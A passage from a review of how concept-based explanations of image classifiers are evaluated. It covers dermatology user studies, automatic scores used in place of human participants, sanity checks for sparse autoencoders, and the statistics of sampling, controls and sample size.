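The next study from the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer benefit. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the system's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well. Adding the explanation raised balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), an average gain of slightly less than half an image per person. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

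The researchers offer several reasons for the difference from their earlier result. The new system was more accurate and showed only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the old one listed everything it detected. Dermatologists also no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. The shorter explanation is a plausible cause, because people struggled with long checklists. However, the 1.9-point difference between the two gains could easily be chance, since the reported p-values imply standard errors of about 0.9 and 1.1 points for them.

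The order of the phases also weakens the evidence, because everyone saw the same images twice and the explanation always came the second time. Chanda and colleagues argue that physicians rarely remember individual medical images, although they note that the research supporting this comes from radiology. But even people who don't remember their first attempt can do better on the second, because they have had practice or take more care. A control group that saw the diagnoses twice without explanations would show how much of the 2.8 points came from the second look.

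Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists' gaze paused more often when they saw explanations. The average number of pauses per image rose from 14.2 to 16.7 when they agreed with the system, and from 19.6 to 22.7 when they disagreed. They evidently didn't just accept the diagnosis. However, some increase was to be expected because the explanations added text and outlines to the screen. Difficult lesions could also cause both more looking and more disagreement. As Chanda and colleagues acknowledge, eye tracking can't reveal why someone looks at something, so it can't show whether an explanation changed anyone's mind.

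There was no significant difference between the two phases on images that the system got wrong. This is mildly reassuring about overreliance, but such images were a minority of the 16 that each dermatologist saw.

### Letting people correct the concepts

Instead of only reading a concept explanation, a person can change it. In a concept bottleneck model that adds up weighted concept scores, changing the score of concept k from cₖ to c′ₖ changes the score of a class by

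Δy = wₖ(c′ₖ − cₖ),

where wₖ is the concept's weight for that class. The person judges what is in the image, and the model works out what follows.

De Santis and colleagues corrected a skin-lesion diagnosis in this way, but they already knew it was wrong. A doctor would have to find the mistaken concept among the correct ones without knowing the correct diagnosis. Corrections help only if the person judges concepts more accurately than the model on the images they correct.

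If Chanda's melanoma system has found exactly two characteristics that indicate melanoma, a clinician who rejected one of them would change the diagnosis to nevus, which could spare the patient a biopsy or cause a cancer to be missed. Since clinicians choose such different characteristics for the same image, two of them might well correct the system in opposite directions. In both melanoma studies, dermatologists gave their own diagnosis without changing the system's characteristics, so the results don't show what such corrections would do.

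An experiment by Lee and colleagues (2021), which Vaccaro and colleagues describe in their 2024 analysis, comes closer. Physical therapists reviewed a system's analysis of a patient and gave it feedback on individual features. The system's revised assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the feedback and 75% for the therapists alone. The therapists evidently had information about the features that the system lacked, and the system was better at combining the features.

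Few experiments have divided the work in this way. The 2024 analysis included only three, and their average advantage over the better of people alone or AI alone was 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In one of them, people who edited AI-written summaries produced worse summaries than people who wrote their own. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results on both measures, with the same caveats as for explanations. Untrained people may also introduce errors, as happened when workers filled in checklists for Ramaswamy and colleagues.

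A user could correct a SpLiCE explanation by deleting a wrong word or changing its weight. Bhalla and colleagues tested this kind of edit on a simple classifier trained on the concept weights of celebrity portraits. When they removed the influence of glasses, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.59, while accuracy at classifying gender fell from 0.89 to 0.85. The edit mostly affected its target, but the researchers chose it themselves. Other users would have to find every word that carries the same information, such as both "glasses" and "eyewear".

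Features from a sparse autoencoder would also need reliable names, because a radiologist can't sensibly correct a feature without one. An experiment with experts would therefore have to test the names as well as the decisions. Otherwise, if the experts' decisions didn't improve, researchers couldn't tell whether the features were useless or just badly named.

### Searching a dataset for bias

Bhalla and colleagues mainly propose SpLiCE for other decisions, such as whether a dataset is biased and needs repair. Their main example is CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They decomposed the images in the "woman" and "man" classes and combined the results for each class. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for women. For men, the only clothing concepts in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then checked the images and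 found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

This shows that a concept list can point to a real bias, which the researchers confirmed in the images. But they chose the two classes and interpreted the lists themselves, so it is a demonstration, not a user test. It also doesn't show how much SpLiCE helped, because someone who looked at 20 random images from the "woman" class would see two or three of this kind on average, and would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one.

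SpLiCE's advantage should be greater when there are many classes to check. Browsing 20 images from every class in CIFAR-100 means looking at 2,000 images, whereas SpLiCE requires reading 100 lists. Browsing also works badly for rare biases. If a bias affects only 1% of a class, 20 random images will include an example just 18% of the time, though a list of the most common concepts might also miss it.

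Finding a bias in a dataset is also different from finding one in a model. The "swimwear" result shows what CLIP recognises in the dataset's images of women, but it doesn't show whether a classifier trained on the dataset would use swimwear to recognise women. Researchers could test this by training such a classifier and removing the concept, as they did with glasses.

A user study would need biases that the researchers know about in advance. The husky and wolf task already had one, and people who saw CRAFT's concepts predicted the classifier's labels so well that most had probably spotted the bias. However, they had only two classes to consider, and they were asked to predict labels rather than search for a problem. A person auditing a dataset doesn't know which classes, if any, have a problem.

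To test this, researchers could plant biases in some classes of a dataset and ask participants to find them. One group would get concept lists, and another would browse the images for the same amount of time. The score would have to include false alarms, because almost any list contains something that looks suspicious. Suppose 5 of 100 classes have a planted bias, and participants with concept lists flag 80% of these and 10% of the rest, which is 4 classes with a planted bias and 9 or 10 without one. Whether the lists helped would then depend on how long it took to check the flagged classes and how many biases the browsing group found in the same time.

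## Automatic scores used in place of people

Researchers can test one or two explanation methods by asking people to find planted biases, but they can't test thousands of features or dozens of dictionaries this way. At that scale, they replace participants with a formula, a language model or existing human labels for images. Scores based on image similarity have the most supporting evidence from human studies. Scores that use a language model as the participant have much less, and in some experiments the model solved the task without using the explanation.

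### What a substitute has to show

Zimmermann and colleagues ran choice experiments on 767 neurons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of those experiments at $12,000, or about $16 per neuron. At that price, testing a CLIP dictionary with 60,000 features would cost more than $900,000, and a second training run would produce different features to test.

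Zimmermann's team published its participants' answers partly so that others could use them to develop an automatic measure. Researchers could then train models to score well on that measure. But a model might learn to raise its score in ways that don't help people, so a measure that agreed with people's answers before such training might not agree with them afterwards.

Early comparisons between people and machines gave little support for using automatic scores in place of people. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), people and a classifier identified facial expressions in partly masked photographs. People made no mistakes when they could see more than 45% of the pixels, while the classifier was right only about 60% of the time. The choice of explanation method also affected people's accuracy more clearly than the classifier's.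 Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, likewise concluded that machine-only metrics didn't allow a clear comparison of methods and didn't represent what matters to people.

An automatic score used in place of people needs to match their judgments of the same items. If researchers use it to rank features, it has to match judgments of individual features, not just of whole models. It should also be low for meaningless features, such as those of an untrained SAE. A score can pass this second test without reflecting what people understand, because trained and untrained features differ in many ways that no participant would notice.

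### Image similarity

The choice task, in which participants pick which of two new images activates a neuron, is easy to automate. Klindt and colleagues let a program choose by computing, for each new image x,

s(x) = max sim(x, xₖ), for k = 1, …, 9,

where x₁ to x₉ are the strongly activating images. The program picks the new image with the higher value. Its similarity measure, LPIPS, compares how an existing image classifier responds to two pictures.

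For neurons in ResNet-50, the program's choices agreed well with people's choices only in the earlier layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71. The AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. This result is modest, and the earlier layers matter least for concept lists because CLIP's embedding comes from the end of the network.

The program's accuracy was often close to 100%, which left little room to compare neurons. Klindt and colleagues therefore scored each neuron by the average similarity among the five images that activated it most. The human data support this index only indirectly, because they were used to test the program's choices. Like the MonoSemanticity score, the index will be low for a feature that responds to stripes on very different objects.

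*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) keeps the choice task but replaces the program's yes-or-no result with a probability. Its Machine Interpretability Score is the average probability of the right choice over many pairs of images. If the program gives the right image a probability of 0.55 for one neuron and 0.95 for another, both choices are correct, but the score differs between the neurons.

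They report that the score correlates well with human measurements. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a version of the same work, reports that it also reproduces the human ranking of models. According to the workshop abstract, a further experiment with people confirmed the score's predictive power. The score is the best-supported substitute for people in the choice task.

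However, the human data it reproduces cover neurons, not SAE features, and include choices that people made by elimination. A program that compares the new images with both strong and weak examples could also choose by elimination. The click and description tasks that Colin and colleagues used would be a better check on SAE scores, because they cover features from CLIP and SigLIP and can't be solved by elimination.

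### Language models as participants

In the simulatability tests, people learned from explained examples and then predicted a model's output. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the people with a language model, called the simulator. The simulator predicted the outputs of text classifiers that identified professions from biographies, sentiment in film reviews and emotions in tweets.

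The simulator first reads a description of the task, sometimes with the concepts that matter most for each class. In most versions, it then sees examples with the classifier's predictions. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for new texts without explanations. The score is

accuracy = (number of texts for which Ψ(x) = f(x)) / (number of texts),

where f(x) is the classifier's output and Ψ(x) the simulator's prediction. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, 24,560 experimental settings cost about $7.

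Non-negative matrix factorisation, the kind of method CRAFT uses, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second, followed by the classifier's own neurons and then by giving no explanation. Two older methods, PCA and SVD, ranked below giving no explanation. Two Gemini models gave similar rankings, but Poché and colleagues ran no comparison with people and acknowledge that they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

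They also found that explanations made no detectable difference when the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, could see the class names, apparently because it classified the texts itself. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", explanations clearly helped.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found problems with both versions. With visible class names, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets without any examples or explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score only 50%. Even if it matched every correct prediction, a score of 70% would require it to match 40% of the errors:

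0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%.

The simulator and the classifier can agree closely because they make similar mistakes. The content of the explanations often had little effect on the scores. In one comparison of medical professions, an SAE explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while SVD gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

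Hiding class names also let explanations score well by revealing those names. The researchers added a deliberately empty explanation that only names the predicted class, such as the concept "surgeon" for "Class_0". It beat every real method, although it reveals nothing about how the classifier decides. Explanations in the original study helped mainly when class names were hidden, so that study's ranking may partly reflect how well each method's words revealed the names. SpLiCE lists that contain part of a class name would benefit from the same flaw.

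Explanations helped the simulator most clearly with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where it couldn't rely as much on its own knowledge. The 2026 experiments used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning. Larger models may use explanations better, but they may also solve the task better without them.

### Predicting activations from captions

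Language models can also test how well a description of a feature predicts the feature's activations. The result is called an autointerpretability score, which researchers first used on features inside language models. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted it to images by turning them into text.

They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a captioning model describes the textures, shapes and colours in each of the 16 patches. For each feature, they take the ten images that activate it most. A language model from the Gemma family reads the captions for five of these, with each patch's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and infers the common concept. It then receives only this concept and the captions of ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones, and predicts the activation of all 160 patches.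 The score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²),

where aᵢ is the real activation of patch i, pᵢ the prediction, and ā and p̄ their averages.

A correlation can be high even if the predicted values are off, as long as they follow the right pattern. Gemma named one feature in a bird dataset "green vegetation" and predicted activations of 9, 8, 4, 9 and 9 for the first five patches. The real activations were 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5, but the correlation over all patches was 0.76. The name may also be too narrow. Among the patches described to Gemma, a blue sky had an activation of 6, the same as a leaf, while a bird's feathers had 3. The feature may respond to backgrounds in general, and "vegetation" would still predict it fairly well because many of the birds sit among plants.

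When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the method uses information from the captions. But the same SAE scored 0.20 with the smallest Gemma model. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* makes the related criticism that tests that first generate a description make it hard to separate the quality of the description from the interpretability of the feature. A low score for images may also come from a poor caption.

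### Two features and sixteen people

To check the score against human judgment, Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people and excluded five whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, leaving 16. The participants did the same task as Gemma for two features, one for tree branches and one for water, but saw the images instead of captions and rated each patch from 0 to 2. This took 25 minutes on average.

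Each feature had ten test images. Six of the 20 had no activation in any patch, which leaves the correlation undefined. For the other 14, the researchers compared Gemma's score on each image with the participants' average score and found a correlation of 0.62. The 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation,

artanh(0.62) ± 1.96/√(14 − 3) = 0.725 ± 0.591,

which converts back to a range from 0.13 to 0.87. At the lower end, Gemma's scores would account for about 2% of the variation in people's scores, and at the upper end for 75%. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side would take roughly 150 independent images. The 14 images may not even count as independent, since they come from only two features.

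The main problem is that the study compares images, whereas the score is meant to compare features. More images of branches and water would not solve this. An image may be easy for both Gemma and people because water fills its lower half, but that doesn't show that people find high-scoring features easier to understand than low-scoring ones. Both Gemma and the participants did better on water than on branches, but with only two features, they would agree on the order half the time by chance.

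Both features also had clear meanings, so the study can't show whether Gemma would struggle with the features that confuse people. Removing participants who gave vague descriptions made this harder to detect, because a vague description can mean the feature is unclear.

Gemma scored 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, compared with 0.51 and 0.63 for the average participant. Chiaburu and colleagues present this as a success for the automated method. But outscoring people is a potential problem for a method meant to replace them, because a feature could score as interpretable even when people can't predict it.

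### Disagreement between metrics

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the score with six standard metrics across 27 SAEs, trained on three datasets and three image models (DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary classifier). Only three pairs of metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those had the opposite sign from what the theory behind SAEs predicts. For example, sparser SAEs had more near-duplicate directions, when they should have had more distinct ones. The table shows averages for each type of SAE, except in the duplicates column, which shows the range of the highest cosine similarity between any two directions.

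| SAE type | Features active | Duplicates | MonoSemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.21–0.31 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.75–1.00 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.84–0.99 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The evidence for the finding about duplicates is weaker than it would normally be with 27 SAEs. SAEs of the same type have almost the same sparsity, so any correlation with sparsity in effect compares three types that also differ in other ways. The vanilla SAEs are barely sparse, with about 6,000 of 12,288 features active on each patch, compared with about 20 per image in the SAEs of Pach and colleagues.

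The low MonoSemanticity scores probably come from the formula. Chiaburu and colleagues divide by the number of image pairs, as the printed definition does, instead of by the sum of the weights. A feature that is active on few images then gets a low score however similar those images are. DINOv2's own neurons, which have some value on every image, scored 0.060 to 0.061, higher than the SAE features in all four layers tested. The SAE features scored higher on autointerpretability in all four layers. The two scores might disagree less if the researchers used the weighted average.

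The results show more convincingly that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a high autointerpretability score. All 27 SAEs explained at least 89% of the variance in the embeddings, but their average autointerpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

### Human labels and edited images

SAE features can also be compared with labels that people have attached to images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings and looked for the features that best matched each label in two datasets. The bird dataset CUB has labels for 312 attributes, such as belly pattern, and MSCOCO has labels for the objects in everyday scenes.

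One label may correspond to several features, so they select up to three and count the concept as present if any of them is active. They measure the match by

F1 = 2 × (images with both) / (images with the label + images with an active feature).

Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies. One feature is active on 50 of them and on 10 other birds, so its F1 is 100/160 = 0.63. If a second feature is active on 30 more of the striped birds and 5 more of the others, the pair's F1 is 160/195 = 0.82. Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE when they compare sizes.

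A match could still come from a background that often accompanies the concept. To test this, they used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. If the match is right, features for "spotted" should switch on and features for "solid" should switch off. Their TAPAScore is

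TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem,

where Δadd and Δrem are the average changes in activity for the added and removed attributes. If "spotted" switches on in 40 of 100 pairs and off in 5, Δadd is 0.35. If "solid" switches off in 30 and on in 10, Δrem is −0.20, and the score is 0.55. The maximum is 2 for birds but 1 for scenes, where the edits only remove objects.

When Klotz and colleagues replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, the matching score fell clearly and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. The MonoSemanticity score, averaged over all features, hardly changed. A second measure of monosemanticity, FMS, failed this test on birds but not on scenes. CKNNA, which measures how well an SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of the original embeddings, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

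The two new scores don't always agree, because features can match the labels better without responding better to the concepts. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of birds, features matched the labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but their responses to the edits peaked early and then worsened sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

They call their framework "human-grounded" because people wrote the labels, but no participants judged the features. A feature that clearly represents something gets no credit if that thing has no label. CUB's attributes describe only the birds, so the branch feature that Chiaburu's participants mostly recognised would match none of them. A group of three features can also match a label well even if a person would not understand any of the three on its own.

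Image edits would suit SpLiCE, whose concepts already have names. Researchers could remove an umbrella from a photograph and check whether the combined weight of "umbrella" and its near-synonyms falls. This would test whether SpLiCE's concept list responds to the object, but not whether people use the list correctly.

### Clarity and trust

*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) also uses labels, but to evaluate concept bottleneck models. Its Clarity metric combines a model's accuracy with the sparsity and precision of its explanations. Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive, and precision is the share of active concepts that are in the image. If a model uses 10 of CUB's 312 attributes for a bird and 7 are right, sparsity is 97% and precision is 70%.

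They chose precision because ordinary accuracy is misleading when most concepts are absent. A bird in CUB has about 32 of the 312 attributes on average, so a model that marks every attribute as absent would be about 90% accurate. Precision also helps identify models that classify well by using concepts that aren't in the image, similar to the bottleneck model that used "bird pizza".

In a human study, Panousis and Marcos found that Clarity matched participants' trust more closely than standard metrics or any of its own components. This supports using Clarity to predict trust, but people can trust an explanation without making better decisions, as the first melanoma study showed. Precision can also penalise a faithful explanation, such as SpLiCE's "doll" for pictures of people in kimonos.

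### Scores for random features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had either their feature directions or their activation patterns restricted to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on causal editing, while the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. They conclude that current metrics can't be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

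These versions were only partly random, so some of their features may have been meaningful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two more drastic tests on an SAE for the language model Gemma 2. One replaced the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, with a random one. Scores fell sharply on all six benchmarks, including automated interpretability. The other shuffled the decoder, which determines what each feature contributes to the reconstruction. Automated interpretability did not detect this damage because it depends only on when features are active.

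Chiaburu and colleagues' score also cannot detect errors in the decoder, because it uses only the SAE's encoder. If someone shuffled the decoder, a feature could still fire on water and get a high score while adding the direction for branches to the rebuilt embedding. Labeling that feature "water" in a concept list would then misdescribe what it contributes.

### Where substitutes have earned use

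Image-similarity scores are good enough to pick out the very coherent and very incoherent features among thousands, leaving people to judge the many in between. Where labels exist, edited images are a sensible way to compare training runs or dictionary sizes, because they test whether a feature responds to a known change.

Language models can help test a simulatability study before researchers recruit people. They can show, for instance, that the task is solvable without explanations or that the lists give away the answer. ConSim describes its method as an approximation that can motivate human studies. A gain in a language model's accuracy doesn't yet show that people will predict the classifier's outputs better. None of these scores measures whether an explanation helps someone decide when to overrule the classifier.

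Automatic predictions are safer when people still provide the answers. For example, Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP to choose which images workers should label. Poor predictions from SigLIP made the estimates less precise, but the estimates were still based on the workers' labels.

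## Sampling, controls and statistics

Most papers on explainable AI never test their explanations with people. Estimates of the share that do range from under 1% to about 20%. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of academic papers. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read these 253 and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

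The 0.7% figure is almost certainly an undercount. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "test", "trial" or "feedback", but not "study", so a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study" counts as untested. The SpLiCE paper would not be among the 18,254 papers at all, because "interpretable" never appears next to "AI" or "machine learning" in its title or abstract. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. They also cite a 2023 review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had an evaluation with users. That figure is probably closer to the true share for papers at those conferences.

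Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, examined how researchers run user studies of model explanations. They searched five years of papers from nine conferences for keywords on both explanations and user studies, and kept 97. In just over 55% of the studies, each participant saw only one condition (a between-subjects design). In about 30%, each participant saw all conditions (a within-subjects design), and the rest mixed the two. Explanations usually made people feel they understood a model better, but tests of that understanding gave mixed results.

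Many studies are small or omit basic details. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report the number of participants. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, analysed 220 user studies and found that most gave no reason for their sample size. Most papers also generalised beyond the population they studied, and quantitative studies with broader conclusions did not tend to have larger samples. In health care, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants, only six of which acknowledged the sample size as a limitation.

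### Choosing images and features

Randomly drawn images show how a method usually performs, while hand-picked ones can make it look better or worse. Both surveys of CLIP concept lists left out wrong predictions. Some researchers instead include more wrong predictions than a model normally makes, which gives them enough errors to analyse but changes the average score. Suppose participants predict a model's output 70% of the time when the model is right and 40% when it is wrong. With equal numbers of both, they score 55%. If the model is normally right 80% of the time, their score in ordinary use would be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. Reporting separate scores for right and wrong model predictions avoids this problem.

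For their 2026 comparison of six models, Colin and colleagues drew 559 images at random, one from each of the broad categories that together cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The features that mattered most to CLIP's predictions for these images make up only about 7% of its dictionary. The results apply to the features a person would see in an explanation of an ImageNet prediction. A random sample of features would show what the typical feature is like, and a sample of the highest-scoring features would show only how good the best ones are.

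Researchers with a fixed budget can test many features a few times or a few features many times. For k features with m answers each, the variance of the average score is

τ²/k + σ²/(km),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true scores between features and σ is that of single answers about the same feature. The second term depends only on the total number of answers, km. For a given total, spreading the answers over more features therefore always gives a better estimate of the average. Ranking individual features is a different goal and requires many answers about each one.

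Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a pilot study of 80 neurons. Averages over random subsets had a standard deviation of 0.014 for subsets of 30 neurons and 0.006 for subsets of 60. The second figure understates the variation when sampling from a whole model, because 60 neurons are most of the 80. The smaller subsets imply a standard deviation of about 0.10 between neurons, so the average of 60 neurons drawn from thousands would have a standard deviation of about 0.013.

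### Who takes part and whose answers count

Most explanation studies recruit people without special expertise, according to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). The survey recommends reporting participants' knowledge of the subject, AI and data analysis, and measuring it objectively instead of relying on their own estimates. Crowd workers can judge whether a set of photographs shows one concept, but they are less suitable for testing whether SpLiCE helps people audit datasets, since most dataset auditors have technical training.

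The internal surveys for PCBM-ReD and Discover-then-Name probably relied on colleagues, who are easy to recruit but may recognise the new method or want it to do well. Hiding which method produced each concept list reduces this risk, though people who know the project may still guess.

Attention checks are questions that anyone who reads them can answer, and researchers usually exclude people who fail them. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tested a chat tool that guides people in reading explanations, excluded only 4 of 320 participants for failing attention checks. Colin and colleagues excluded about 14% of theirs. They kept people who passed at least four of six practice trials, answered all four attention trials correctly and finished within three standard deviations of the average time. The practice rule needs the most care because people who fail easy trials may find the explanations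 hard to understand, and removing them raises the scores.

Results can also depend on participants' experience. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked 128 people to rate charts about a model's behaviour, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. The gain appeared in all seven scenarios and was largest for participants with the least exposure to explainable AI. A sample of specialists would probably have shown a smaller effect.

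Truss and colleagues pre-registered their experiment. Pre-registration means publishing the hypotheses, measures, exclusion rules and sample size before collecting data, so that readers can check whether researchers tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked. A survey that compares a method with two rivals on three questions, as SpLiCE's does, allows six tests. If the methods don't differ and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% at the usual 5% level, and about 6% at the 1% level that Bhalla and colleagues used.

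Ethics boards review a study's risks to participants, including how researchers obtain consent and protect privacy. The board at Bhalla and colleagues' institution exempted the SpLiCE survey because it posed no risk, and participants could stop at any time. Colin and colleagues obtained approval and informed consent, and paid participants about $16 an hour. Neither an exemption nor an approval shows that a study has enough participants or suitable controls.

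### Control conditions

Rong and colleagues warn that comparing explanation methods always produces a winner, even if none of them helps. Control conditions show whether something other than the explanation could have produced the result.

| Control condition | Rival account that it tests |
|---|---|
| No explanation | People find the answer from the photograph or from general knowledge. |
| Random words from the dictionary | Any list makes people more attentive or more trusting. |
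| Shuffled lists, so that each photograph has another one's list | The method's usual vocabulary helps, even when the words don't belong to the image. |
| Another method's list of equal length | Any sensible description of the photograph works as well. |

The experiment by Truss and colleagues had a condition without text but none with uninformative text of the same length, so part of the gain may come from the mere presence of a fluent paragraph. For concept lists, random words are only a rough control for this effect, because participants who see "tuxedo, gravel, invoice" beside an image of a beach will soon stop reading the lists. Any difference in scores may then reflect differences in effort.

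Shuffled lists, which pair a photograph with the words produced for another, are a better control than random words because they contain words that the method produces, at their usual frequency. If people do as well with a list from another photograph of the same class, the original list contained information about the class but nothing useful about the particular image. Using a list from a different class is an easier test to pass, and shows only whether the words have to fit the photograph at all.

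When researchers compare two methods, both lists should have the same number of concepts, because a longer list has more chances to include an apt word and takes longer to read. The comparison method should also be strong. Suh and colleagues found evaluations in which the alternative explanation contained grammatical errors or flawed logic. A strong baseline for SpLiCE would be an image tagger that never uses CLIP. If people predicted CLIP's labels equally well from the tagger's list, SpLiCE's list would have helped them by describing the photograph, without revealing anything specific to CLIP.

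Controls also show the real chance level. In the choice task, for example, participants scored above 50% even with uninformative images. Controls can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, however. Rong and colleagues recommend testing faithfulness with automatic measures before recruiting participants, because an experiment with an unfaithful explanation may measure only a placebo effect.

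### How many answers are independent

If 30 people each rate 20 images, the researchers have 600 ratings, but these contain less information than ratings from 600 different people. A lenient person gives high ratings to many images, so each further rating from that person is partly predictable. The usual correction is the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, D is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 600 ratings are then worth about 600/4.8 = 125 independent ones. An analysis that ignores this makes the standard error too small by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2.

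The same correction applies when researchers plan a sample. Statistical power is the probability of a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose that guessing gives 50% correct answers and they want to detect a true score of 60% at the 5% level. The number of independent answers they need is

n = [(1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194,

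where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Multiplying by 4.8 gives about 931 answers, which requires 47 people at 20 trials each.

Longer sessions do little to reduce the number of people needed. With 100 trials each, the study would still need 41 people, and it would need at least 39 however many trials each person completed. With five trials each, it would need 70 people but only 350 answers. The correlation of 0.2 is assumed, and a pilot study should estimate it. In a within-subjects comparison, a person's general leniency affects both methods equally and cancels out, so the correlation that matters comes from some people consistently favouring one method.

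*Explanation Navigator* is one of the studies that planned its sample size. Its power calculation gave a target of 318 people across six conditions, assuming a conventional "medium" effect rather than one estimated for the tool. If the true effect were half as large, the study would need about four times as many people.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used simulations to estimate how small a difference typical rating studies can detect. It examined 117 comparisons from a 2019 conference on language processing, where the most common design had three people rate each of 100 texts. With realistic variation between people and texts, this design had adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even under favourable assumptions, detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take ten or more ratings per text. When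 small studies do produce significant results, they tend to exaggerate the true effect.

### Why images are a sample too

The design effect corrects for repeated answers from the same person, but answers about the same image are also correlated. One method may produce a good list for a beach photograph by chance, and people who see that photograph will then tend to prefer that method. Adding participants makes the result for this photograph more certain but doesn't show whether it holds for other photographs.

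*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that an analysis should treat stimuli as a sample, just as it treats participants. This applies even if researchers did not draw the stimuli at random, as long as they could have used others and want their conclusion to cover those too. However, no choice of model corrects a biased selection.

A mixed-effects model handles both samples. Suppose that each person i says how strongly they prefer method A's list to method B's for image j, on a scale from −2 to 2. The model is

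yᵢⱼ = μ + pᵢ + sⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the average preference, pᵢ is person i's general tendency to favour A, sⱼ is the advantage that A has on image j, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining variation. The model estimates how much the p's vary between people and the s's between images, and uses both to calculate the uncertainty of μ.

Let the standard deviations be 0.4 for people, 0.6 for images and 1.0 for the remaining variation. With 30 people and 20 images, the variance of the estimated μ is

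0.4²/30 + 0.6²/20 + 1.0²/600 = 0.0053 + 0.0180 + 0.0017 = 0.025,

and the standard error is √0.025 = 0.16. A plain t-test on all 600 answers would give 0.05. An average preference of 0.2 would then appear to be four standard errors from zero when it is really 1.3, which is far from significant.

Most of the variance comes from the images. Recruiting 300 people instead of 30 would lower the standard error only to 0.14, whereas using 60 images with the original 30 people would lower it to 0.11. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is also a sample, so researchers need lists from several training runs to generalise to the training method.

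### An illustrative design

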